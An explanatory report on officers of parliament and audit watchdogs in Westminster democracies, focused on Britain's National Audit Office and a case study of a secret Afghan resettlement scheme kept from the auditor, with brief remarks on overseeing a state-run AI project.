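# Officers of parliament and audit offices in Westminster democracies, and what they offer for oversight of AI

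## What an officer of parliament is

An officer of parliament is an official who checks on the government under statutory powers, works independently of ministers and reports to the legislature. The best-known example is the auditor general, who examines how a government spends public money. Some countries give the same status to ombudsmen, information and privacy commissioners, and budget officers. The idea belongs to the Westminster system of parliamentary government, which began in Britain and which Canada, Australia and New Zealand have each adapted.

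### How governments control parliaments

*Is the Westminster System of Government Alive and Well?* (Norton, 2022) traces the name "Westminster system" to the form of government that developed in nineteenth-century Britain, whose parliament sits in the Palace of Westminster. Scholars use the term loosely. *Why there is no such thing as the Westminster model* (PSA Parliaments, 2020) reports a review of 239 texts, 71 of which never defined it. In a Westminster system, ministers sit in the legislature and stay in office only while it has confidence in them, and this feature matters for watchdogs. The party or coalition that commands a majority forms the government. The prime minister, the other ministers and the departments they direct make up the executive.

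In practice the executive mostly controls the legislature, even though members of parliament (MPs) can vote a government out. *Constitutional guardians* (Thimont Jack and Pannell, 2022) points out that MPs are also party members who won their seats on a manifesto, and they may feel more loyalty to it than to parliament's duty of scrutiny. The British government also controls much of the Commons timetable. If a government with a majority loses in court, it can use that majority to change the law the judges applied, because Parliament can make or unmake any law. Ministers have even tried to determine who would chair the Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister, and the Hansard Society's *Who chooses the scrutineer?* urged MPs to resist the attempt.

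This control depends on the majority holding. In 2019, when the government had no reliable majority for its Brexit policy, MPs took over the timetable and passed an Act requiring ministers to ask the European Union for more time if Parliament approved neither a deal nor leaving without one.

### Watchdogs that ministers control

Governments appoint many of the people who inspect them. *Parliament's watchdogs* (Hazell, Boo and Pullar, 2022) identifies an obvious tension in this arrangement. The British borders inspectorate is an example. Under the *Border and Immigration Inspectorate* provisions of the *UK Borders Act 2007*, the Secretary of State (in practice the Home Secretary, who also runs the border) appoints the chief inspector, on terms that may cover dismissal. The inspector reports to the minister, who must lay the reports before Parliament but has no deadline for doing so and may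 omit some material.

David Neal, a former head of the Royal Military Police, took the post in 2021. In 2023 the government decided not to renew his term, after Home Office officials had called his reports "excessively critical", according to EIN (2024), an immigration law information service. Both his predecessors had served second terms. By February 2024, Civil Service World reported, the Home Office had yet to publish 14 of his reports. Neal then gave a newspaper figures showing that border officers had checked only 144 of 687 "high-risk" flights at London City Airport. The Home Office replied that the airport had wrongly classed many low-risk flights as high-risk, and accused him of releasing misleading data. The Home Secretary dismissed him on 20 February, a month before his term ran out, for breaching his terms of appointment and losing the minister's confidence. Neal said the unpublished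 reports had left him no choice but to go to the newspaper. When he spoke to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee on 19 March, the government had released 13 of 15 reports and the post was vacant (*Electronic border management systems*, 2024).

Any watchdog might lose the post for going to the press, as Neal did, but in his case one minister chose the inspector, ran the department he inspected, held back his reports and then judged the offence. The reporting line has not changed since. ICIBI, the same inspectorate, also sent *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (2026) to the Home Office first, for the Home Secretary to lay before Parliament.

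Ministers can also weaken a watchdog in less obvious ways. They cut the budget of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an advisory body on ethics in government, in 2001 and again in 2012. In 2020 Sir Alex Allan, the prime minister's adviser on ministerial conduct, found that the home secretary, Priti Patel, had broken the ministerial code. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, disagreed and kept her in office, and Allan resigned. His successor, Lord Geidt, resigned in 2022, and the next prime minister, Liz Truss, would not commit to appointing anyone. Thimont Jack and Pannell suspect that a watchdog not set up by statute may soften its criticism because it knows how easily a government could abolish it.

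### A term without a settled meaning

Making the watchdog an officer of parliament takes some of these levers away from ministers. Which levers, and how many, varies, because the term has no settled legal meaning. Barnes (2025), in *Appointment of Officers of Parliament*, a study for Canada's Library of Parliament, finds no definition in federal statute and works from six criteria instead:

- the Governor in Council, in effect the cabinet, appoints the officer by formal commission;
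- one or both houses approve the appointment by resolution;
- statute guarantees the length of the term;
- one or both houses can remove the officer by resolution;
- the officer's reports go to the Speakers, who preside over the houses;
- the officer is independent of the government of the day.

Nine officials are on the list, but not all of them fit the definition exactly. The House of Commons, for example, appoints the Chief Electoral Officer directly by resolution. Terminology also varies within the Canadian government. The Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, calls the nine "agents of Parliament" and reserves "officers of Parliament" for people such as the clerks of the two houses.

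*Erskine May*, the standard guide to British parliamentary procedure, describes officers of parliament without defining the term. *Parliament's Watchdogs* (Ferguson 2010) draws four categories from that description. Members elect some officers, including the Speaker, and the Crown appoints others, including the Clerk of the House. The Speaker appoints certain senior staff, and statutes create the remaining posts, of which the Auditor-General's is one. Only the statutory officers are watchdogs, while the others help parliament run itself.

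The same job can therefore make someone an officer of parliament in one country but not in another. Canada's Privacy Commissioner is an agent of Parliament. Britain's Information Commissioner, who also polices the handling of personal data, heads a public body that is on the executive side of government but reports directly to Parliament. New Zealand has worked out criteria for creating officers of parliament and had three such offices when Ferguson wrote.

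### What each kind of officer may do

Auditors do two kinds of work. In a financial audit, they check that an organisation's accounts are accurate and its spending lawful. In a performance audit, called a value-for-money audit in Britain, they examine whether public money was spent economically, efficiently and effectively. Suppose a government builds ten hospitals at twice the estimated cost. A financial auditor would check that the money was spent on the hospitals and that parliament had authorised it, while a performance auditor would examine why they went over the estimate and whether they have enough beds.

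In Britain the Comptroller and Auditor General, an officer of the House of Commons, does both tasks with the staff of the National Audit Office (NAO). HM Treasury's guide for officials, *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015), reports that the auditor gave opinions on some 500 sets of accounts and the NAO carried out 65 to 70 value-for-money studies a year. The law bars the auditor from questioning the merits of policy objectives, so the auditor cannot ask whether the country needed ten hospitals.

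An ombudsman's work starts with a citizen's complaint about unfair treatment by a public body. Ferguson regards New Zealand's Ombudsmen as an extension of the citizen's old right to petition parliament. The Ombudsmen can request a response to their recommendations, but no formal rule obliges the government to respond to the Auditor-General's.

Information commissioners take complaints from people who believe a public body has wrongly refused them records. Privacy commissioners oversee how organisations collect, use and protect personal data, and some, such as Canada's, cover private companies as well as government. Britain combines the two roles in one commissioner, who has enforcement powers over public authorities and private firms.

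Budget officers mostly look ahead, unlike auditors, who review past activity. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer analyses the government's budget and spending plans and estimates for committees and individual members what proposals would cost. Before an election, the officer also estimates the cost of a party's promises if the party asks. The Library of Parliament explains in an earlier edition of Barnes's study that the budget officer was one of the library's own officials until a 2017 amendment created a separate officer of Parliament.

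Two other offices fit none of these types. Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner investigates wrongdoing that public servants disclose and hears complaints of reprisals against them, but cannot enforce a settlement. New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment reviews the government's policies themselves, which auditors are generally not allowed to do.

### Six questions to ask of any watchdog

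Since the title guarantees so little, it is more useful to ask the following about each office:

1. Who appoints the officer?
2. Who sets the budget?
3. What records can the officer obtain?
4. Do the officer's findings bind anyone?
5. Who controls publication?
6. Who can remove the officer or abolish the office?

The questions overlap with five tests of independence that Ferguson takes from the Canadian scholar Paul Thomas. For auditors, the answers can also be compared with eight principles endorsed in 2007 by the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the world body for national audit offices. Under the current text, the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), the head of an audit office should have a long fixed term and be appointed and removed through a process independent of the executive. The executive should not control the office's money. The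 auditor should have "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to documents, and should decide what goes into reports and, within the law, when they are published. INTOSAI concedes that no audit office meets every provision, and some fall far short. *Making SAI independence a reality*, from the Pacific association of audit offices (PASAI), describes Commonwealth auditors whom governments can remove without proper process and others who have trouble getting their findings to the public.

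A bad answer to one question can undermine good answers to the others. For example, the IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) describes the case of an auditor with a broad mandate but too little money to carry it out.

The fourth question differs from the others because the intended answer is usually "no". New Zealand's officers cannot enforce their findings because, according to Ferguson, an officer who could do so might usurp the elected members. They rely on the House to act, which makes publication more important, since an officer who can neither enforce findings nor publish them has very little influence.

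The government's majority matters again for the sixth question. Britain's Electoral Commission, which regulates elections and party finance, answers to a committee of MPs under the Speaker rather than to a minister. But under the Elections Act 2022 it must "have regard" to a strategy statement that the government writes and Parliament approves. The commissioners protested in writing that this was inconsistent with their independence, but the government went ahead. Thimont Jack and Pannell saw nothing in the first statement that conflicted with what the commission would have done anyway, but they worried about later governments.

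A statute is still worth having. A prime minister can leave a non-statutory adviser's post empty without debate, but to change an Act, the government must defend the change in public and keep the support of enough MPs to pass it. A government with a secure majority may find this more embarrassing than difficult.

### The audit cycle

Most of what officers of parliament achieve comes through a slow routine, which the British Treasury describes in detail in its guidance. First, the Comptroller and Auditor General chooses a subject, and NAO staff discuss the scope with the department and ask for its records. NAO staff are legally entitled to relevant documents and to an explanation of them, but they still depend on officials to hand the material over. The Treasury warns officials that a refusal would be "irregular and unacceptable to Parliament", a threat of censure whose force depends on how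 much Parliament objects.

The auditors then share their emerging findings and a draft report with the accounting officer, usually the department's most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. The accounting officer comments on whether the draft is accurate, complete and balanced. Both sides try hard to agree the facts, because MPs dislike hearings that turn into arguments about them. If they can't agree, the auditor decides the text and the report includes the department's disagreement. This stage catches mistakes, but it also lets the department bargain over wording before anyone outside has read the draft.

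The next step is tabling, the formal presentation of the report to parliament, after which anyone can read it. The Comptroller and Auditor General can present value-for-money reports without going through a minister, a right David Neal did not have. The department gets a copy at least two days beforehand, mainly so that it can prepare for questions.

The public accounts committee may then hold a hearing. The British committee has up to 16 MPs in proportion to party strength, so a government with a majority normally has most of the seats, but the chair comes from the largest opposition party. The committee can send for "persons, papers and records", and it can hear evidence in private when national security is at stake. It normally questions civil servants rather than ministers, because it does not challenge policy. It usually publishes its own report within four or five weeks of the hearing.

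Finally, the government responds to each recommendation, either accepting it with a target date or rejecting it with reasons, and reports on progress twice a year. According to the Treasury, governments have accepted and tried to implement around 90 per cent of recommendations. That share is impressive, but a committee that avoids questions of policy seldom asks a government to give up something it badly wants.

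All of this would apply to a state-run AI project, meaning one in which a government owns or directs the development of highly capable AI. Ministers would hold the records and control the money, and they would have security reasons, some of them good, for telling parliament little. An inspector they appointed would be in David Neal's position. An officer of parliament would be harder to dismiss, but would need access to classified material, and staff who understood it. An auditor working under the British rule on policy could report that the project had wasted money, but could not question the government's decision to start it.

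## Britain: the Comptroller and Auditor General and the National Audit Office

Gareth Davies, the current Comptroller and Auditor General, began a ten-year term in June 2019. In 2025-26, with the roughly 1,100 staff of the National Audit Office (NAO), he certified 413 sets of accounts and published 61 value-for-money reports, according to the NAO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). He also issued 23 qualified opinions, meaning opinions with reservations about the accounts. Ministers cannot appoint him on their own, dismiss him, set his budget or stop him from publishing. Parliament established this arrangement over 145 years, through three main Acts.

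### How Parliament built the office

Before 1866, one official released money to the government and a separate body of commissioners audited the accounts afterwards. Parliament had fought a civil war largely over taxing and spending, as the NAO's history, *The early years*, points out, but it still had only weak control over what ministers did with the money. To strengthen that control, William Gladstone, Chancellor of the Exchequer from 1859 to 1866, established the Committee of Public Accounts in 1861. The *Exchequer and Audit Departments Act 1866* then merged the two older offices into one and required every department to produce annual accounts for the new Comptroller and Auditor General to examine.

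The Act gave the auditor the kind of security that judges already had. Under section 3 he held office "during good behaviour", and the Crown could remove him only on an address from both Houses of Parliament. Under section 4 his salary of £2,000 a year came straight from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, so MPs did not have to vote it every year. But he still depended on the Treasury, which was at the centre of the spending he was supposed to check. Section 8 let the Treasury appoint his staff, and under section 9 he needed its approval for the rules he set on how departments drew up their accounts.

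His task was also narrow. Section 27 of the *Exchequer and Audit Departments Act, 1866* (Irish Statute Book text) required him to check whether departments had vouchers for their payments and had spent the money for the purpose Parliament intended. If Parliament voted money for a warship and the Admiralty could produce receipts for one, the accounts passed, even if the ship had cost twice what it should. At first he and his staff had to examine every transaction. This became unrealistic as government grew during the First World War, so an Act of 1921 let them check a sample and rely partly on departments' own controls.

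From the 1960s, MPs and academics complained that the auditor had no express power to report on value for money when he chose to, and that he was not independent enough of the government. The *National Audit Act 1983* dealt with both complaints. It began as a private member's bill, proposed by a backbench MP rather than a minister, and had wide support from all parties. The Act made the auditor an officer of the House of Commons and gave him the power to report on value for money. It also replaced his old civil service department with the NAO and gave control of the NAO's funding to a new body of MPs, the Public Accounts Commission.

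After 1983 the auditor was well protected from ministers, but he had no fixed term and ran the NAO without a statutory board. Removing him took a vote of both Houses, a procedure poorly suited to a dispute about expenses. This became a problem in 2007, when newspapers criticised Sir John Bourn, Comptroller and Auditor General since 1988, over the cost of his official travel and hospitality. The criticism was especially damaging because his office examined other people's spending, and he retired in January 2008.

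The Commission had ordered a review of the NAO's governance in 2007, and the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* put the review's recommendations into law. *The early years* mentions the review but leaves out the expenses. The Act limited the auditor to a single ten-year term and set up a board, most of whose members come from outside the NAO. Unlike the two earlier Acts, which had mainly protected Parliament's auditor from the government, it dealt with how the auditor should be overseen.

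### Appointment, pay and removal

Under section 11 of the 2011 Act, the monarch appoints the Comptroller and Auditor General on an address of the House of Commons. The prime minister moves the motion for the address, but first needs the agreement of the MP who chairs the Committee of Public Accounts. The term is ten years and nobody can serve twice, so the Comptroller never has to please a prime minister to keep the job.

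Other sections guard against influence through pay and jobs. The prime minister and the committee chair jointly set the auditor's pay before the appointment, and section 13 forbids performance-related pay. Section 12 bars the auditor from holding any other Crown post. For two years after leaving, section 15 bars a former auditor from working for a body that the NAO audits or taking a Crown post, except for a few other public audit jobs. This makes it harder for a minister to influence the auditor with the prospect of a later job.

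The committee chair's agreement matters more than the Commons vote, which a government with a majority can normally win. Because the chair is an opposition MP, the prime minister needs the consent of a political opponent. The requirement that the chair come from the opposition is in the House's own rules, which a majority could change, and not in the 2011 Act.

The same procedure applies to the chair of the NAO's board, who is also a Crown appointee (Schedule 2, paragraph 3). On 2 July 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, moved that the House ask the King to appoint Michael Jary to the post from 10 January 2027, when Dame Fiona Reynolds's term ends. Westminster Brief's *National Audit Office* (2026), a copy of the official record, contains two speeches: Starmer's and a short welcome from the committee chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, a Conservative. The House then agreed to the motion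 without a vote.

The debate was very thin. Clifton-Brown had also chaired the appointments panel, so the scrutiny had come earlier, and the two sides had nothing left to argue about by the time the motion reached the House. Jary had previously been the government's lead non-executive director, an outside adviser on how departments run themselves. Some people will see that as useful experience and others as a sign that Jary was rather close to Whitehall, but an opposition MP had the chance to object and did not.

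Removing an auditor is harder than appointing one, because section 14 requires an address of both Houses. A government would therefore need the support of the Lords as well as the Commons, and it seldom has a party majority in the Lords. The section lists no grounds for removal, and the law no longer includes the Victorian phrase about good behaviour, so the two Houses could legally remove an auditor for any reason.

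Abolishing the office might be easier than dismissing the person who holds it. Under the Parliament Acts, the Commons can pass most bills over the Lords' objections after a delay of about a year. A government whose MPs stayed loyal could therefore rewrite the 2011 Act.

### What the auditor may examine

Section 17 of the 2011 Act gives the auditor "complete discretion" over how to do the job, including whether to start a value-for-money examination. Under section 7A of the 1983 Act, the auditor must consider any proposals from the Committee of Public Accounts but need not adopt them. Neither Act gives ministers the power to order or forbid such an examination. Section 9 of the 1983 Act lets the auditor report the results to the Commons.

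Section 6 of the 1983 Act gives the auditor power to examine value for money in government departments and many other public bodies. Section 7 adds bodies whose members the Crown appoints, if they get more than half their income from public funds. Payments for goods and services do not count towards the half. A private AI company working for the government under contract would therefore fall outside section 7, although the auditor could still examine the department that paid it.

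For these examinations, the auditor's right to documents and explanations comes from section 8. The right has limits:

- It covers only documents in the custody or under the control of the body under examination (or, in some cases, of a local authority that it funds). If only a contractor has a document, the auditor may not be able to demand it under this section.
- The section contains no penalty for refusing.
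- The auditor has to know that there is something to ask for, which was a difficulty when ministers ran a secret programme to resettle Afghans.

Section 6(2) of the Act bars the auditor from questioning the merits of policy objectives. The Act defines policy to include any government policy that relates to the audited department's functions. The auditor can still report that the government is failing to reach its goal, or that it does not know whether it is succeeding.

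In practice this leaves the NAO a good deal of room to criticise. In 2025-26 it published an analysis of the whole asylum system, following cases from one department to another. According to Reynolds, the NAO concluded that the system was failing too many people and wasting time and money. It could reach that conclusion without taking a view on how many people Britain should admit.

### Who sets the NAO's budget

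A government that cannot dismiss an auditor might still try to underfund the office. To prevent this, the law puts the Public Accounts Commission between the NAO and the Treasury. Under section 2 of the 1983 Act, the Commission has nine members: the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, the Leader of the House of Commons and seven other MPs whom the House appoints. None of the seven may be a minister, but the Leader of the House normally sits in the cabinet.

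Under section 23 of the 2011 Act, the auditor and the NAO prepare an estimate of what they need and submit it to the Commission. The Commission must consider any advice from the Committee of Public Accounts or the Treasury, and it can change the figures before it puts them to the House of Commons, which votes the money. The Treasury can therefore argue for a smaller budget but cannot impose one. The *NAO Main Estimate 2026-27* (2026) explains that the NAO is also outside the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets spending limits for government departments.

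The latest budget round took about ten weeks. In February 2026 the National Audit Office (2026) asked for £112.9 million net of its own income, £0.7 million more than the year before but 1.5 per cent less after inflation. The Committee of Public Accounts questioned Davies and his colleagues on 12 February and called the spending plans appropriate in a letter of the same date, *National Audit Office proposed Main Estimate 2026–27* (2026). The Treasury advised on the plans on 4 March, in a *Letter from the Treasury Officer of Accounts to the Chair* (2026). The Commission approved the full request on 21 April, including £4.5 million for capital spending.

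There is no sign that the National Audit Office's budget was squeezed in earlier years. Its net spending rose from £78.2 million in 2021-22 to £110.3 million in 2025-26, an increase of 41 per cent before adjusting for inflation. The NAO attributes this to a larger number of audits, stricter quality standards and investment in technology and security. The government spends about £1.1 trillion a year, so the net cost of auditing it is roughly a penny for every £100. The NAO expects its net spending to stay at around £112 million until 2028-29, although it also expects to audit more organisations. It is hard to judge from outside whether the NAO needs no more than this or has guessed what the Commission would accept.

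Parliament directly funds about three-quarters of the NAO's work. Audit fees, services to overseas bodies and rent from spare floors in its London building fund most of the rest. Some tenants are bodies the NAO audits, such as the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which it invoiced for about £305,000 in rent and service charges in 2025-26. The NAO keeps its audit teams out of the leases and says it lets space only where the rent is immaterial to both sides.

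The governing party can still influence the NAO's funding through the Commission. Five MPs attended the November 2025 hearing recorded in the Public Accounts Commission's *Oral evidence* (2025), and three of them, including the chair, Clive Efford, belonged to the governing Labour Party. If a government's MPs on the Commission wanted to cut the NAO's budget, section 23 would not prevent them. But they would have to make the cut under their own names, whereas a minister with direct control of the budget could make it in a line of a spending settlement.

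### What the NAO's board controls

Under Schedule 2 of the 2011 Act, the board has nine members. Five are non-executives from outside the office, including the chair. The other four are the Comptroller and Auditor General, who is also the NAO's chief executive, and three employees. The Commission appoints the non-executives other than the chair, and all five can serve at most two terms of up to three years each. The board has a quorum only if most of the members present are non-executives.

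The board has its strongest influence over resources. Schedule 3 requires the board and the auditor to prepare a joint strategy, including a ceiling on the resources the auditor can use each year, for the Commission's approval. The NAO has to supply the staff and services the auditor requires, up to that ceiling. The auditor also needs the board's approval to take on certain work outside the statutory duties. An auditor who wants to spend heavily now has to agree the plans with a board on which outsiders hold five of the nine seats.

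The board also monitors how the auditor does the job and may give advice, which the auditor must consider but does not have to follow. It can tell Davies that a study would cost too much, for example, but it can't tell him what the study should conclude. A code of practice sets out the relationship in more detail, and the Act requires the code to reflect the principle that the auditor has complete discretion under section 17. Any limit on that principle needs the agreement of the Commission, the NAO and the auditor, so the auditor can veto it. The code must also restrict what non-executives may say in public about the auditor's work.

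### The Comptroller's approval

The Comptroller and Auditor General still acts as comptroller. Most tax revenue goes into the Consolidated Fund at the Bank of England, and the Treasury cannot take money out until the Comptroller has approved it. HM Treasury's *Consolidated Fund Account 2025-26* records receipts and payments of £915.8 billion, although transfers within government inflate the figure.

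The NAO described the daily routine in a reply to a freedom of information request, *FOI 1603* (2024). The Treasury sends a request for each payment to the Exchequer Section, a small team at the NAO. The team checks that the payment falls within the relevant statute and then grants a "credit", the old word for an authorisation. The Treasury cannot instruct the Bank of England to pay until the credit is granted. At the end of each banking day, Davies or one of his directors authorises a statement of all the credits the NAO has granted.

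The Comptroller has very little choice in how he uses this power. Under section 15 of the 1866 Act, he "shall" grant the credit when the Treasury asks for sums that Parliament has authorised. He can't refuse because he thinks the government will waste the money, and section 15 gives him no authority to release money that Parliament has not authorised.

The check also operates at a high level. The 1866 Act, as first passed, let military money leave the Exchequer under the general heads of "Army" and "Navy", with no further detail. The Comptroller still checks the release of money from the central fund, not what a department then buys with it. A department could spend authorised funds badly, or on a project that MPs had never heard of, without giving him grounds to stop the payment. New Zealand's auditor has a stronger version of the same role.

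The Comptroller role also gives a prime minister a reason not to leave the post empty. The 2011 Act sets no deadline for proposing a new auditor, and an acting replacement can serve for only six months. But the government needs someone to grant credits so it can pay its bills, so a long vacancy would probably cause ministers more trouble than an unfriendly auditor would.

### The savings that the NAO claims

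The NAO measures its value partly in money. It claims that its work produced a financial benefit of £2.6 billion in 2025, or £24 for every £1 of its net spending in 2025-26. Its target was £15, recently raised from £10. The results vary a lot from year to year. For 2024 it claimed £5.3 billion, or about £53 for every £1.

The NAO counts a benefit only if it can be quantified, has already happened, and resulted at least partly from the NAO's work. It deducts any significant direct costs of making the change. It then claims the full amount if the department would not otherwise have acted, half if the NAO encouraged a department that may already have intended to act, and a quarter if the NAO added momentum to work already under way.

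A panel of senior NAO staff assesses the evidence, and the NAO asks the department to confirm that the data and calculations are reasonable. Crowe, the accountancy firm that audits the NAO, reviews the result. For 2025 it found that the NAO had applied its principles properly and stated the impacts reasonably. Crowe's review is useful, but the total still involves guesswork, because nobody can observe what a department would have done without the NAO. The choice between a quarter, a half and the whole also makes a great difference to the total.

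The NAO also uses the word "savings" loosely. The 2025 total includes £443 million for fraud and error that it believes the government avoided by designing its energy bill support schemes more carefully. Another £110 million went to electricity customers through lower costs, not to the Treasury. Some benefits recur, such as the £247 million for recovering tax debts, which is the fourth of nine yearly claims. The NAO also counts £15 million from abolishing an application fee for child maintenance, which helped parents but ended a charge the government used to collect.

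The Treasury disputed two of the largest items, both from cuts to tax reliefs. The NAO claimed £464 million from a reduced limit on a relief for people who sell businesses, and £171 million from less generous research tax relief for smaller companies. It argued that it and the Committee of Public Accounts had pressed the government for years to find out whether its tax reliefs worked, and that this pressure had informed the cuts. The Treasury and the tax authority objected that the gains came from a policy change that Parliament had made by statute.

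Both sides have a point. Given section 6(2), it is a little odd for the auditor's office to take credit when policy changes. But a performance auditor should ask whether a tax relief achieves its purpose, and a government may well change the policy if the auditor finds that it doesn't. The two items make up about a quarter of the total. Without them the NAO would still have claimed about £18 for every £1, which is above its target.

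The target could distort the choice of studies, since it rewards work on subjects where gains are easy to measure in money, such as benefit fraud and tax collection. The NAO says it also values better planning, information and governance, which it reports on separately. But a study that leads a department to admit to Parliament that there is a serious risk counts towards the £2.6 billion only if someone can put a monetary value on the result.

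## Britain: a secret programme kept from the auditor, 2023 to 2026

From late 2023 until July 2025 the British government planned and ran the Afghanistan Response Route, a secret scheme to resettle Afghans that it now expects to cost around £850 million. It did not tell Gareth Davies, the Comptroller and Auditor General. Because he did not know the scheme existed, he never asked about it, and ministers had no need to dismiss him, cut his budget or refuse him a document to avoid his scrutiny.

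### The breach and the court order

Britain had troops in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 and employed many local people, who then risked reprisals from the Taliban. In April 2021 the Ministry of Defence opened a resettlement scheme for them, the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy (ARAP). David Williams, the ministry's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant) from 2021 to 2025, later told the Defence Committee about the scheme's early months (*Afghan data breach and resettlement schemes*, 2026). He said the ministry had expected to bring over about 4,000 people but received around 200,000 applications. Officials kept the applicants' details in spreadsheets on a shared site because they had no proper casework system.

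On 22 February 2022 an official emailed one of these spreadsheets to a few people outside government who were helping to check applications. The official meant to send about 150 names, but the file also contained hidden data on about 18,700 applicants and some of their relatives. According to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), the ministry discovered the breach on 14 August 2023, after someone posted the details of ten people on Facebook. Two journalists also contacted the ministry about it.

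The ministry asked the High Court for an injunction to stop the press reporting the breach. On 1 September the court went further and granted a super-injunction, which also bans anyone from reporting that the order exists. The court accepted the ministry's assessment that the Taliban would be highly likely to obtain the data if its loss became widely known. The government served the order on eight media organisations, according to a later statement by the defence secretary, John Healey, on Parallel Parliament (2025).

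In a November 2023 judgment, the High Court noted that the injunction did not restrict what anyone could say in Parliament, although the parliamentary authorities might take it into account when deciding what members could raise. An MP who knew about the breach could therefore have tried to raise it, but ministers decided not to tell MPs. Healey said this was because wide publicity would have made the Taliban more likely to get hold of the list.

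The ministry did tell the Information Commissioner's Office about the breach, within days. In 2023 the office fined the ministry £350,000 for a separate breach, which had exposed Afghan applicants' email addresses in 2021. In this case it decided that it could not investigate the breach itself, because of the super-injunction and because much of the material was Secret or Top Secret. It instead reviewed the ministry's internal investigation and suggested lines of inquiry, and it did not issue a fine.

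### The secret scheme

In autumn 2023 ministers began planning a new route for people on the list who did not qualify for ARAP but seemed to be in particular danger. On 16 November a cabinet committee asked the ministry to plan for about 150 people and their immediate families. The committee approved the Afghanistan Response Route on 19 December. On 25 March 2024 it extended the offer to about 2,300 more people and 11,500 of their relatives. The first invitations went out in April.

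Labour replaced the Conservatives in government that July. According to Williams, the new ministers confirmed the larger scheme in the autumn and kept it secret until the following summer, although they had inherited the secret and it had begun with somebody else's mistake.

In January 2025 the ministry commissioned Paul Rimmer to review the policy. He reported in June that the Taliban seemed unlikely to target someone merely for being on the list, and that the data might not have spread as far as the ministry had feared. He called the scheme "an extremely significant intervention" for what was probably a limited additional risk. The ministry closed the route to new offers on 4 July. On 15 July the judge lifted the super-injunction, and Healey told the House of Commons about the breach, the order and the scheme.

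In August 2023 the ministry believed that publicity could get people killed, which was a serious reason for secrecy. That reason less clearly justified keeping the programme from the auditor.

### What the ministry told the auditor

According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Afghan data breach*, the ministry told one person at the NAO, an audit director, that there was a secret matter relating to a data breach, which it could not share. It did not disclose the operational consequences, the number of people affected or the possible cost. It also told the director not to pass on even this much to anyone else in the NAO.

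The director had too little information to judge whether the matter affected the accounts, and could not ask Davies for advice. The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the decision to tell a single director "frankly chaotic". He and Davies did not learn of the scheme until the court lifted the order. The ministry's published accounts for 2023-24 did not mention the data loss, although a department's annual report is supposed to summarise losses it has reported to the Information Commissioner.

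Williams made the decision not to brief Davies, and he explained it in October 2025 in a letter that the committee published, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Defence* (2025). He gave three reasons:

- Ministers had already decided against briefing parliamentarians.
- Telling Davies would have "extend[ed] the circle of knowledge" without allowing any meaningful scrutiny while the order was in force.
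- It might have made Davies's relationship with Parliament difficult.

The last reason has some force, because Davies regularly attends the committee's hearings. He would have had to sit beside MPs as they questioned the ministry, knowing something important about its spending that he could not tell them.

The argument about meaningful scrutiny is weaker. Davies could not have published a report, but he could have asked Williams in private how the ministry was recording the cost, and the answer would have worried him. Williams was also the ministry's accounting officer, so he was deciding whether the auditor could usefully examine spending that he was himself accountable for.

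The committee did not accept his reasons. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), MPs concluded that the ministry could have told both Davies and their chair in confidence, but chose not to. The Treasury's account of the rules supports the MPs' conclusion. In August 2025, David Fairbrother, the Treasury official who advises on how departments account to Parliament, confirmed in *Letter from the Treasury Officer of Accounts at HM Treasury* (2025) that ministers in both governments had decided to restrict the information. But he explained that a department can sometimes share secret matters with a committee in confidence, and that the auditor must receive whatever he needs to give an opinion on the accounts, even if the public cannot see it.

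Davies's statutory right to documents did him little good because he did not know what to ask for. If the ministry had refused a request, he could have taken the dispute to Parliament. The Independent and other news organisations spent nearly two years trying to scrutinise the ministry's actions in secret court hearings, while Davies, who audited the ministry, did not know there was a case.

### Counting the cost afterwards

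Once the scheme was public, the NAO examined it quickly, doing fieldwork in July and August 2025 and publishing its report on 3 September. The NAO set out the facts and did not try to judge whether the scheme had been good value.

The ministry had offered places under the new route to 1,531 of the applicants on the list. It expected 7,355 people, including the applicants' families, to come to Britain as a direct result of the breach, and 3,383 had arrived by June. The NAO also reported that up to 27,278 people affected by the breach might be resettled in Britain, but most of them qualified under ARAP anyway.

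The costs were much less certain:

| Cost of the breach | Ministry's estimate, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Resettlement, already spent | about £400 million |
| Resettlement, still to come | about £450 million |
| Legal costs | at least £2.5 million |
| Compensation | unknown |

The NAO would not endorse the £850 million total for resettlement because the ministry had not given it enough evidence that the figures were complete and accurate. The ministry also estimated the cost at £128,000 per person. For 7,355 people that is about £940 million, or £90 million more than the total, though the ministry may have assumed that some people would not come.

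The ministry could not say exactly what it had spent because it had recorded the scheme's costs together with the rest of its spending on Afghan resettlement. It told the NAO that it did this to comply with the super-injunction. Davies's staff therefore could not have found the scheme by looking through the ministry's management accounts. The Public Accounts Committee noted that the ministry later accepted it could have kept the costs separate. It could presumably have done so using an internal code with a name that did not reveal the scheme.

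The committee asked the ministry to explain how it was now recording the costs separately. The government rejected this recommendation in January 2026, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026), and gave a different reason. It argued that the two schemes shared transport, housing and support services, and that separating the costs would take too much work. It offered a yearly estimate instead, in which the ministry would multiply the average cost per person across both schemes by the number of people resettled through each. This method assumes that people on the secret route cost the same as everyone else, so it cannot show whether secrecy made the scheme more expensive.

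The Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026) blamed the cost partly on choices that ministers made under the injunction, including how many people to bring, how fast to move them and where to house them. EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach* quotes the MPs as describing "limited democratic, audit or public scrutiny" of these decisions. The National Audit Office reviewed all the Afghan schemes together and found that weak governance and poor sharing of information had probably raised costs and left resettled people worse off. A value-for-money audit ordinarily covers such problems. Nobody can know whether the ministry would have listened if Davies had raised them in 2024, but by the time he could, the government had already spent about £400 million.

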